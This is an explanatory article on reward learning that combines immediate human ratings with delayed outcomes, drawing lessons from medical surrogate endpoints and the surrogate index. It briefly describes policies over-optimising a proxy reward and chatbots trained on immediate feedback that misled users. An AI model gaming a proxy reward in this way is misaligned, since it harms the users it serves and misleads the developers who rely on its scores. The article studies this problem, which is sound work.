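# Combining Delayed Outcomes with Immediate Human Ratings in Reward Learning

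## What are fast ratings and slow outcomes, and why combine them?

Reward learning trains a model by scoring its outputs. Developers use it when good work is easier to recognise than to specify, such as a clear summary or a helpful answer to an angry customer. The model being trained, called the policy, produces an output, which receives a numerical score called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the policy to make outputs with high rewards more likely.

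That number can come from people who judge the output on the spot, or from what happens afterwards, such as whether the patient recovered, the code kept working or the customer kept the purchase. Ratings arrive within seconds to hours, and developers can collect many of them, but the raters may all err in the same direction. Outcomes are closer to what the developers want, but they arrive late, exist for few cases and depend on much besides the output. Combining the two can help because developers can use a small set of outcomes to find where a large set of ratings is wrong.

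### From comparisons to a reward

The best-known form of reward learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer. Third, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the language model towards higher scores. A training run needs scores for far more answers than people could read, so the reward model scores them in place of human raters. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective".

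Most preference data consist of comparisons. A rater sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 at

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

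Suppose answer 1 scores 2 and answer 2 scores 1. With this difference of 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that the rater picks answer 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, so a score of 2 has meaning only in comparison with another score.

Developers fit the model by penalising it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked answer 1 and 1.31 if the rater picked answer 2. Training adjusts the scores to make the average penalty small. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this method as logistic regression on reward differences. The book advises developers to check a reward model on comparisons it has not seen and on the behaviour it produces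 downstream, and not to read its raw score as an absolute measure of worth.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the Bradley–Terry formula: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only the difference in scores matters, and annotators are interchangeable. It notes that real data often violate these assumptions. The formula also treats disagreement among raters as random scatter around a true score, and it has no term for a mistake that all the raters share. If they all like long answers, the fitted model will treat length as quality.

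Outcomes can also train a reward model, but they rarely come in pairs. A customer receives only one reply, so developers cannot observe what would have happened after a different one. They can instead fit a model that predicts success or failure from a single output. Lambert describes "outcome reward models" of this type for mathematics problems, where the label records whether the final answer was correct. Such labels are available within seconds, so "outcome" in this name does not imply a delay.

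### Notation

Four letters cover every setting below.

- X is the context: the customer's question, the patient's history, the bug report.
- A is the output that the policy produces in that context.
- S is the rating, the fast signal. Where raters compare two outputs, S records which one they preferred.
- Y is the outcome, the slow signal.

A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing A given X. Developers want the policy with the highest average Y, so they would like to know E[Y | X, A], the expected outcome of a given output in a given context. A reward model fitted to individual ratings instead estimates E[S | X, A], the expected rating. The cases for which both S and Y exist form the outcome-labelled sample. Developers can measure how much the two functions differ only in this sample.

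### How the two signals differ

Random noise and systematic error need separate treatment. Noise varies from case to case and averages out, so quadrupling the number of ratings halves the margin of error on their mean. Systematic error points the same way each time, and collecting more ratings doesn't reduce it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two familiar sources of systematic error in preference data. A labeller may prefer a longer response because it looks more helpful, or may reward confidence when the answer is wrong.

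*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows systematic error in immediate ratings through an experiment with 200 participants, who shopped in a simulated store with help from one of two chatbots. One chatbot was trained on immediate feedback and the other on feedback given after the evaluator had seen a simulated consequence of the advice. A language model played the evaluator in both trainings. Right after the conversation, participants rated the chatbots almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once they learned whether the product met their requirements, the rating of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback fell to 2.65, while the other's was 3.71. The regret rates were 64% and 23%, respectively. Collecting more immediate ratings would not have revealed this difference. The store was artificial and nobody lost money, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real shops.

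The table sets the two signals side by side in three fields. In each cell the fast signal comes first.

| | Clinical trial | Code change | Sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals | Tumour growth on a scan; survival | Reviewer's verdict; upkeep over the following years | Click; purchase that the customer keeps |
| Delay | Months; years | Minutes to days; months to years | Seconds; days to weeks |
| Coverage | Most patients; few deaths by the time of analysis | Every reviewed change; only changes that a project accepted | Everyone who saw the offer; the few who bought |
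| Noise | Readings of scans vary; people die of many causes | Reviewers disagree; later edits have many causes | One click means little; purchases are rarer and so noisier |
| Systematic error | A drug can slow a tumour without lengthening life | A reviewer can favour tidy code that proves hard to change; untouched code may simply be unused | Catchy wording draws people who will not buy; a kept purchase may reflect a tedious returns process |
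| Cost | Shorter trial; longer follow-up and often more patients | Reviewer's time; years of tracking | Almost nothing; tracking of orders and returns |

The clinical column uses the word "rating" loosely, since a scan is a measurement and takes months to show anything. But like a rating, it substitutes for a slower outcome, in this case survival. Such an early measurement is called a surrogate endpoint. The time it saves depends on the disease. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* draws on eight trials with 21,480 patients who had an early form of breast cancer. It took about 72 months for a fifth of them to relapse or die, and about 156 months for a fifth to die. *An urgent call to raise the bar in oncology* cites a retrospective analysis in which using tumour progression in place of survival saved a median of about 11 months. *Inclusion of phase III clinical trial costs in health economic evaluations*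 reports median cost estimates between $19 million and $200 million for a single late-stage trial, while Lambert puts serious budgets for preference data at $100,000 to $1 million.

In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a language model at Meta to write advertisements. Their goal was to increase purchases, but they trained on clicks because they considered purchase data too sparse and noisy. They took past advertisements that differed only in their text, marked the version with the higher click rate as preferred, and fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to the pairs. In a ten-week randomised test with 34,849 advertisers, the new language model raised click rates by 6.7%. Clicks were also the main measure of success, so it is unclear how much the model increased purchases.

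### An outcome is slow only by comparison

Code is the best example of how "outcome" is a relative term. A quick look at a change takes seconds, while running the project's tests takes minutes. A passed test seems like hard evidence compared with the quick look, but more like a first impression compared with a year of maintaining the code.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how often project maintainers would accept AI-written code changes that pass automated tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 changes written by AI agents. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after comments, so the figure is a poor guide to what current agents can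 do. It does show that a change can pass the tests and still not be good enough to merge. The maintainers' judgments were also noisy. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the same projects had already merged, and METR used that 68% as its baseline for a perfect score.

Acceptance is in turn a proxy for what happens to the code afterward. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, cite a classic analysis by the engineer Barry Boehm, which put maintenance at around 70% of the cost of software, as a reason to look past the merge. They measured how long each of 854,139 lines of accepted code in 215 projects stayed unmodified, and the results depended heavily on how they analyzed the data. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across projects found that developers modified code by the autonomous agent Devin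 sooner than human code. When they allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only 3 of the 22 did. Even after a longer wait, somebody still has to decide what counts as a modification and whether an untouched line is a good sign, and Y depends on those decisions.

### Three uses, and the errors that matter in each

A team can use a combined signal to choose between policies, to train a reward model, or to train a policy directly.

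Choosing between policies only requires ranking their averages correctly. Errors on single outputs mostly average out, and an error that raises every policy's ratings equally doesn't affect the ranking. The greater risk is an error that differs between policies. For example, if raters reward certainty and the new version sounds more certain than the old one, it can get higher ratings even if it is worse.

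A reward model has the harder task of ordering outputs within the same context. An error that depends only on the context still cancels because Bradley–Terry uses only differences between scores, so raters can be equally harsh on every answer to a billing question without affecting the order. But an error that correlates with a feature of the output, such as its length, affects the scores. Even an accurate fit doesn't show that high reward goes with good downstream performance. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) treats that as a separate question from what reward a dataset teaches.

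Reward errors matter most when a policy is trained directly on the reward. Random noise slows learning without biasing it in any direction, but rare systematic errors can do more harm. If a reward model badly overrates one answer in a thousand, a comparison of averages will barely change, but a policy trained to get high scores will tend to find that answer and repeat it.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes all three uses in one product, a family of social chat models at Meta. The team trained its main reward models on annotators' comparisons of answers, then used those reward models to train each new chat model. A seven-day randomised test on live users compared each new chat model with its predecessor. The team also built models that predicted user behaviour, such as whether a user continued the conversation within ten minutes. Those signals stayed noisy after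 extensive filtering, so the annotators' preferences remained the primary reward. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement. The exception, version 12, had looked unusually strong before its live test, when the reward model scored its answers higher in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic. In the live test, one measure of engagement hardly moved and the other fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to over-optimisation, the pursuit of a score beyond the range where it tracks the goal. Engagement is also a proxy, since people can spend longer with a product that does them no good.

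### A support assistant as the running example

In customer support, for example, some signals of success arrive later than others. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about a referral programme. The main measure was the share of conversations that closed without a human operator. Because a conversation may close without the problem being resolved, the researchers also tracked whether customers came back within 48 hours. In an eight-day randomised test against the older bot, closures without an operator rose from 63.3% to 80.8% and repeat contacts fell from 34.1% to 28.9%.

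A faster signal had misled the researchers earlier. When they compared two versions, an AI judge preferred one in 74.2% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. On live traffic, that version closed 78.6% of conversations without an operator, while the other closed 84.4%. The judge scored how well replies matched templates drawn from human operators' answers, and the version it preferred had been trained partly on matching such templates. The reversal occurred even though the researchers had calibrated the judge against human annotations.

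The running example is a simplified version of this situation with invented numbers. A company has 100,000 conversations between customers and its assistant. X is the customer's problem and A is the assistant's side of the conversation. A rater reads each transcript and marks whether the problem looks solved (S = 1) or not (S = 0). For 2,000 of the conversations, the company also has a 30-day record of whether the problem stayed solved (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0).

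The raters marked 80,000 of the 100,000 conversations as solved. In the outcome-labelled sample the counts are these:

| | Stayed solved (Y = 1) | Did not (Y = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated solved (S = 1) | 1,200 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Rated unsolved (S = 0) | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Total | 1,320 | 680 | 2,000 |

From ratings alone, the company would report a success rate of 80%, with a 95% margin of sampling error of about a quarter of a percentage point. This estimate is precise but about 14 points too high. Outcomes alone would give an estimate of 66%, plus or minus 2.1 points, which is correct on average but too coarse for much of the company's work. Suppose a new version of the assistant truly raises the rate from 66% to 68%. With 2,000 outcomes for each version, the margin on the difference is about 2.9 points, so the company could easily miss the improvement even after waiting a month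 for the outcomes.

The 66% depends on the assumption that the company picked the 2,000 conversations at random. If it had relied on customers who answered a follow-up email, people with a grievance might have replied more often, which would have made the 66% wrong as well.

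## What did medicine learn from replacing slow outcomes with fast ones?

Medical researchers have relied for decades on surrogate endpoints, which are fast measurements used in place of slow outcomes. In some cases they later measured the slow outcomes too, and those cases show that a measurement that predicts well which patients will die can still mislead researchers about which treatment will save them.

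### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start too early in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These early beats may cause no symptoms, but DeMets and Friedman report in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that patients with many of them die at about four times the usual rate. About half of the deaths in the year after a heart attack are sudden, presumably because the heart's rhythm fails. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the early beats very effectively, so it seemed that they would prevent sudden deaths.

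US regulators had approved two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, for serious rhythm disturbances, but doctors were also giving them to patients with mild ones. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 people were taking one or the other in April 1989 (Maloney, 1989, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*). There was no direct evidence that the drugs saved lives. According to the ClinicalTrials.Veeva registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, the only drugs against arrhythmia that had lowered mortality after a heart attack were beta-blockers, which also act on the heart in other ways. Most of the trials that found no benefit from other drugs had been small, so people who believed in the drugs could discount the results. A pilot study with 500 patients confirmed that the drugs suppressed early beats, but it was too small to measure an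 effect on deaths.

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began the full trial, known as CAST, in 1987. The investigators planned to enrol 4,400 patients and follow them for three years, and hoped to see sudden deaths fall by 30%. Each patient first tried one or more of three drugs (the third was moricizine) until one of them cut the early beats by at least 80%. The investigators then randomly assigned only the patients who had responded to either the drug that had worked for them or a matching placebo. This was a favourable test for the surrogate, because every patient who received a drug had already had fewer early beats on it.

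The investigators were so confident that they planned a statistical test for benefit only. The independent board that monitored the trial added a boundary for harm before any results came in. In September 1988 the board saw the first figures, with the groups labelled X and Y: 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients in one and 19 among 571 in the other. It judged the numbers too small to act on and chose not to learn which group was which. As DeMets and Friedman explain, even these deaths were a delayed signal. When the organisers later searched the clinics for unreported cases, the September figures became 10 and 22. By April 1989 the gap had crossed the boundary for harm, and the board stopped the encainide and flecainide arms. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results after an average of ten months:

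| | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 (1.6 to 4.5) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 (1.7 to 8.5) |

The drugs suppressed the early heartbeats but multiplied the deaths that suppressing them was supposed to prevent. A later analysis also found more deaths from shock after a new heart attack, and the investigators could not explain how the drugs caused either kind of death.

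Moricizine stayed in the trial. Earlier, every patient had taken an active drug during the initial test period, so nobody could tell whether deaths in that period were unusual. The investigators now gave half of the new patients no active drug for the first two weeks. During those weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of the 660 who took no active drug, and the board stopped this arm too in 1991.

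*The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, a review of the interim results, notes that drug-company records on more than 3,000 patients taking encainide or flecainide outside the trial had shown no sign of such a serious effect. Doctors expect some heart patients to die, so without a randomised comparison group they can't easily tell whether a drug is causing extra deaths.

### Prentice's definition of a surrogate

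In the same month that the board stopped the two drugs, the statistician Ross Prentice published a definition of a surrogate that researchers still use as a starting point. At the time, many researchers called a measurement a surrogate if it correlated well with the outcome. Under Prentice's stricter definition, in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989), a measurement S is a surrogate for an outcome Y only if a test of whether the treatment affects S is also a valid test of whether it affects Y.

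The treatment is what the doctor chooses, so it can take the letter A, which stood for the policy's output above. Prentice's main criterion is then

P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S)

In words, once you know a patient's surrogate, the treatment tells you nothing more about the outcome. Statisticians call this conditional independence. Prentice wrote it for death rates over time, and Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, restated it for outcomes that either happen or don't. Their version shows why the criterion works. The risk under any treatment is an average over the possible values of the surrogate:

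P(Y = 1 | A) = Σₛ P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) × P(S = s | A)

Under the criterion, the first factor on the right does not depend on the treatment A. If the treatment also leaves the surrogate S unchanged, the second factor does not depend on A either, so the treatment has no effect on Y. To infer a change in Y from a change in S, Prentice needed two further conditions, that S predicts Y and that the changes in S do not cancel out in their effect on average risk.

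Researchers usually apply these ideas as four tests. *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials* (Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues, 2002) sets them out: the treatment affects the surrogate, the treatment affects the outcome, the surrogate is associated with the outcome, and the surrogate captures the whole effect of the treatment on the outcome. The fourth test, the conditional-independence requirement, causes nearly all the difficulty.

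Prentice's own example of breast-cancer screening shows how demanding his criterion is. Suppose researchers want to count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths. Their definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that women who fall outside it have almost no risk of dying. Otherwise screening could save lives among those women without changing the count. But the definition must also be narrow enough that, once a woman meets it, her chances of survival no longer depend on whether she was screened. A definition broad enough to meet the first requirement may well be too broad to meet the second.

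Under the criterion, a surrogate is also valid only for particular treatments. Prentice thought that blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but not drugs that lower cholesterol. How much people smoke could serve for comparing anti-smoking courses, but it would be useless for a pill meant to prevent lung cancer in smokers. He was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates in general and pointed to the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, in which blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol differed between the groups as intended, but deaths from coronary heart disease did not differ as expected.

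### How a good predictor gives the wrong answer

The surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves a surrogate, a proxy that correlates with the outcome, but makes the outcome itself worse. The simplest cause is that the treatment also affects the outcome in a way that doesn't involve the surrogate.

Suppose a drug treats arrhythmia. On placebo, half of the patients have arrhythmia. Of those, 8% die, compared with 4% of the patients without it, so the overall death rate is 6%. On the drug, only 20% of patients have arrhythmia. If the death rates with and without arrhythmia stayed the same, the overall rate would fall to 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 4% = 4.8%. But the drug is also toxic and adds 4 percentage points to every patient's risk of death, so the overall rate rises to 8.8%.

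| | Placebo | Drug, as predicted | Drug, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with arrhythmia | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Death rate with arrhythmia | 8% | 8% | 12% |
| Death rate without arrhythmia | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| Overall death rate | 6% | 4.8% | 8.8% |

Among 1,000 patients, the surrogate predicts 12 fewer deaths, but 28 more occur. Patients with arrhythmia still die more often than patients without it, both on placebo and on the drug, so arrhythmia remains a good predictor and studying that correlation would not reveal the problem. The expected benefit is only 1.2 percentage points, so the drug is harmful if its toxicity adds more than that to the risk of death. A support assistant could fail in the same way if it learned to suggest a workaround that pleases the rater because it looks fine in the transcript, but corrupts the customer's data a week later.

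The surrogate may also lie off the causal path. Suppose that early beats are only a sign of a damaged heart and that the damage, not the beats, raises the risk of death. A drug that only suppresses the beats then leaves the death rate at 6%. But the group without arrhythmia now includes 30 patients with damaged hearts, whose early beats the drug has suppressed, for every 50 with sound hearts. The group's average death rate is (50 × 4% + 30 × 8%) / 80 = 5.5%, compared with 4% for patients with the same normal reading on placebo, so the drug has made the reading less informative without harming anyone.

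A common cause can mislead even when the surrogate lies on the causal path. If heart damage accounts for 3 points of the 4-point difference in death rates between the two groups of patients and arrhythmia itself for only 1, then freeing 30% of patients from arrhythmia lowers the overall death rate by 0.3 points, not 1.2. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) describes the same problem at streaming services. People with a lot of free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscription, so a forecast based on viewing time exaggerates the effect of a change to the service on subscriptions. The paper also describes how the forecast can have the wrong sign. A change could greatly increase viewing among people who were going to stay anyway and slightly reduce it among people who were close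 to leaving, so that total viewing rises while subscriptions fall.

The extra deaths in CAST cannot be explained only by the surrogate, early heartbeats, being a sign of damage rather than a cause of death. Suppressing a sign would have left the number of deaths unchanged, so the drugs must also have done harm that the count of early beats did not measure.

### Why one trial cannot verify the criterion

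Prentice's criterion would expose the toxic drug in the example. Among patients without arrhythmia, 4% die on placebo and 8% on the drug, so knowing the treatment helps predict death even after accounting for arrhythmia. But researchers can make this comparison only after counting the deaths, and a surrogate is meant to avoid that wait.

Even when the deaths have been recorded, a single trial rarely settles whether a fast outcome meets the criterion, because the criterion requires the treatment's effect to be zero after adjusting for that outcome. A test that finds no significant effect may only mean that the trial was too small. Freedman and colleagues showed this with a trial of cholestyramine, a drug that lowers cholesterol, in 3,806 middle-aged men. Over about seven years, 6.9% of the men on the drug died of coronary heart disease or had a heart attack, against 8.8% on placebo. When they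 adjusted for cholesterol after one year, the drug's estimated effect shrank by half and was no longer statistically significant, which would usually be taken to mean that cholesterol met the criterion.

The best estimate of the proportion of the drug's effect that cholesterol explained was 50%, with a 95% interval from 7% to 591%, so cholesterol could have been a perfect surrogate or a nearly useless one. The interval was this wide because the drug's total effect was only about two standard errors from zero. With an effect that weak, even a perfect surrogate would have only about a 39% chance of being shown to explain at least half of it. The chance rises above 90% when the effect is four standard errors from zero, which few trials achieve.

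Molenberghs and colleagues also pointed out a deeper flaw. The proportion explained isn't really a proportion, because it can be negative or exceed 100%. In their examples it was 134% in ovarian cancer and −94% in a schizophrenia trial. For the toxic drug above, the total effect is a rise of 2.8 points in the death rate, and the effect after adjusting for arrhythmia is a rise of 4 points, so the proportion explained by arrhythmia is 1 − 4/2.8, or about −43%.

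Hidden common causes are another difficulty. Adjusting for the surrogate in an analysis is not equivalent to controlling it by experiment, a point that *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* credits to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In the earlier example, patients on the drug and on placebo who have the same 5.5% reading differ in a way that nobody measured, so randomisation no longer makes them comparable. A 2024 reporting guideline for trials, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

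### Validation across many trials

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, evaluated surrogates across many trials instead of within one. Using finished trials that recorded both the surrogate and the outcome, researchers can check directly whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on the outcome.

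The method separates two associations that are easy to confuse. The patient-level association asks whether patients with a better surrogate have a better outcome, after allowing for the treatment they received and the trial they were in. The trial-level association asks whether the effect of treatment on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. To measure it, researchers estimate two numbers for each trial i: αᵢ, the effect on the surrogate, and βᵢ, the effect on the outcome. In its simplest form the method then fits a straight line through these pairs:

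βᵢ = θ₀ + θ₁αᵢ + error

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in βᵢ that the line accounts for. At a value of 1, the effect on the surrogate would predict the effect on the outcome exactly. At 0, it would be worthless for judging treatments, however well it predicted the fate of individual patients. Molenberghs and colleagues applied the method to several diseases:

| Disease | Surrogate | Outcome | Patient-level R² | Trial-level R² |
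|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced ovarian cancer | Time to progression or death | Survival | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Advanced colorectal cancer | Time to progression or death | Survival | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Macular degeneration | Change in vision at 6 months | Change in vision at 1 year | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Schizophrenia | Score on a symptom scale | Doctor's overall impression | 0.51 | 0.56 |

Ovarian cancer is the only example here with a strong surrogate, progression, but it saves little time because progression may take years to appear and death typically follows within a few months. In macular degeneration, even the same measurement taken six months earlier can be a mediocre substitute. For cancer more broadly, *Trial Design for Cancer Immunotherapy* describes the trial-level association between progression and survival as usually weak or moderate. Molenberghs and colleagues suggested combining several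 surrogates to do better. Online platforms have since adopted this idea as the surrogate index, which predicts the slow outcome from several early measurements.

A high trial-level R² still holds only for treatments like those in the trials. The four ovarian trials all compared the same two drug combinations, and the researchers treated individual hospitals as small trials to get enough data points. The 0.94 therefore shows that the surrogate works for that comparison, but it is little evidence about a drug that works differently. A straight line fitted to a class of similar drugs accounts for the side effects they share. It can't account for new side effects from a drug with a new mechanism, which may change the final outcome without changing the surrogate. According to *Pathological response in resectable non–small cell lung cancer*, international guidelines on trial statistics also state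 that a relationship found for one therapy need not hold for a therapy with a different mechanism of action. Researchers need trials with widely varying effects to fit the line, but the more varied the treatments are, the less reason there is to expect one line to fit them.

A result from one group of patients also may not hold for another. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review from 2026, argues that doctors applied the CAST result too broadly when they stopped using flecainide in patients with many kinds of heart disease that the trial had not studied. Whether a relationship learned in one setting holds in another is known as the problem of transport. It arises constantly in reward learning, because each new version of the support assistant is in effect a new treatment. If the company has checked its ratings against outcomes for versions that differ only in tone, that check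 doesn't justify trusting the ratings of a version that can issue refunds.

### Approving drugs before the outcome is known

Regulators cannot always wait for this kind of evidence. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious conditions and fill an unmet need. The ordinary route accepts a surrogate only if the FDA regards it as validated. *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* explains that accelerated approval requires only that a surrogate be "reasonably likely" to predict benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients do benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if they don't.

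*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from the FDA, based on surrogate outcomes, between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them (43%). The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, which it could do because it often accepts another surrogate, such as slower progression, as confirmation. Companies had withdrawn 10 uses, and 7 were still undecided.

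A drug without a confirmed benefit may still work. Its confirmatory trial may have been too small, or patients in the comparison group may have switched to the drug when their cancer progressed, which hides a difference in survival. Still, for more than half of the uses counted, patients took a drug for years based on a surrogate, without confirmation that the drug improved the outcomes they cared about. Later evidence sometimes went against the drug. The FDA approved bevacizumab for breast cancer because it delayed progression, then revoked the approval when further trials failed to show that patients lived longer.

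Critics also worry that a lower standard could be misused. In 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug priced at $56,000 a year, because it reduced amyloid protein deposits in the brain. None of the 11 members of the agency's advisory committee had recommended approving it. The manufacturer abandoned the drug in 2024, before completing the confirmatory trial.

Surrogates can get drugs to patients sooner. Using tumour progression saves a median of 11 months, which is longer than some people with advanced cancer have left. A dying patient with no other treatment may reasonably accept a drug with a 43% chance of a proven benefit. The patients in CAST, by contrast, had mild symptoms or none, and 97% of those on placebo were alive at the end of the follow-up. Insisting on slow outcomes also affects which drugs get developed. Bibaut and colleagues cite evidence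 from cancer research that scientists favour treatments they can evaluate quickly, which puts drugs for early disease and prevention at a disadvantage.

HIV viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, is the strongest example of a surrogate that worked. US regulators approve HIV drugs because they lower it. The virus itself destroys the immune system, so viral load closely measures the cause of the disease for every drug that stops the virus from multiplying. Deaths fell steeply after doctors began combining such drugs in the mid-1990s. An earlier candidate, the number of CD4 immune cells in the blood, had captured only part of the effect of zidovudine, the first HIV drug. Biological plausibility alone doesn't explain why viral load worked, since suppressing early heartbeats had also seemed plausible. Viral load became accepted because researchers kept recording illness and death while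 they used it.

That follow-up is the part of accelerated approval most prone to delay, since a company whose drug is already on sale has little reason to hurry. In late 2022 Congress authorized the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Drugs whose confirmatory trials had started before approval were converted to regular approval or withdrawn sooner than other drugs, and the proportion withdrawn was about the same in both groups.

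## How well do early signals predict outcomes months later?

Online platforms can check early signals against later outcomes far more often than medical researchers can. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating for the Long Term* that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 randomised experiments a year. A typical experiment lasts between three days and three months, but the platforms care about results over quarters or years, so they have to predict later effects from early ones. The best-known method is the surrogate index.

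### How the surrogate index works

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, start with two sets of data. The first is an experiment that records each person's background X, treatment A and early measurements S, but ends before the outcome Y arrives. The second is a historical dataset that records X, S and Y for other people, but not the treatment. S can now be a list of signals, such as a rating and whether the customer wrote again within 48 hours. The method has three steps:

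1. In the historical data, fit a model of E[Y | S, X], the expected outcome given the early signals and background. This function is the surrogate index.
2. Use the model to predict an outcome for each person in the experiment.
3. Average the predictions in each arm of the experiment and subtract one average from the other.

In the support assistant's outcome-labelled sample, 75% of the conversations rated solved stayed solved (1,200 of 1,600), as did 30% of those rated unsolved (120 of 400). Suppose the company now randomly assigns new conversations to the old version or a new one, and raters mark 80% of the old version's conversations and 86% of the new version's as solved. The index predicts a success rate of 0.80 × 75% + 0.20 × 30% = 66.0% for the old version and 0.86 × 75% + 0.14 × 30% = 68.7% for the new one. The predicted improvement is 2.7 points, less than half of the 6-point rise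 in the share rated solved.

With several signals and a linear model, analysts multiply the treatment's effect on each signal by that signal's coefficient in the historical regression, then add the results. In an example from Athey and colleagues, a study of smaller classes might find effects on mathematics and reading scores. The historical relationship between these scores and graduation then determines the weight of each, so analysts don't have to choose the weights by judgment.

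### The three assumptions

The average outcome under a treatment depends on two factors, E[Y | S, A] and P(S | A). The experiment provides the second, the share of people with each value of the early signals, but it ended before anyone measured Y, so analysts must estimate the first from historical data. This requires two assumptions. Surrogacy, which is Prentice's criterion, lets them drop A from the first factor. Comparability means that people with the same S and X have the same expected outcome in the historical data as in the experiment. Under a third assumption, unconfounded treatment, the difference between the arms is due to the treatment rather than to who received it.

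Randomisation guarantees unconfounded treatment. Without it, staff might send the easier questions to the new version. Its ratings would then rise, and the index would predict an improvement that the new version did not cause.

Surrogacy fails if the new version affects the outcome in a way that the ratings don't capture. Suppose the new version sounds more certain, and as a result only 70% of its conversations that are rated solved stay solved, compared with 75% for the old version. Its true success rate is then 0.86 × 70% + 0.14 × 30% = 64.4%. The index predicts a rise of 2.7 percentage points, but the rate falls by 1.6, which is an example of the surrogate paradox.

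Comparability fails if the link between ratings and outcomes has changed since the company collected its historical data. If raters have become more lenient and only 65% of conversations rated solved now stay solved under either version, the true improvement is 2.1 points, not 2.7. But if the success rate has dropped by 10 points for both ratings, the error cancels when the company subtracts one version's result from the other's. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) points out that hidden common causes of ratings and outcomes can violate both assumptions at once. For example, skilled customers may rate the assistant highly and also keep their problem solved. If a new version gets high ratings from less skilled customers too, a high rating no longer predicts the same outcome.

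Athey and colleagues derive the size of the error when surrogacy fails. If half of the people receive each version and there are no background variables, it is

error = E[gap(S) × 4ρ(S)(1 − ρ(S))]

Here gap(S) is the difference in expected outcomes between the new and old versions among people with the same signals, and ρ(S) is the share of those people who received the new version. The second factor is close to 0 if one can almost tell from the signals which version a person received, and close to 1 if one barely can. In the support example, the new version handled 52% of the conversations rated solved and 41% of those rated unsolved, so the factor is close to 1 and nearly the whole gap becomes error. If the company assumes comparability and a gap of at most 5 points in either direction, the true effect could be anywhere from about −2.3 to 7.7 points.

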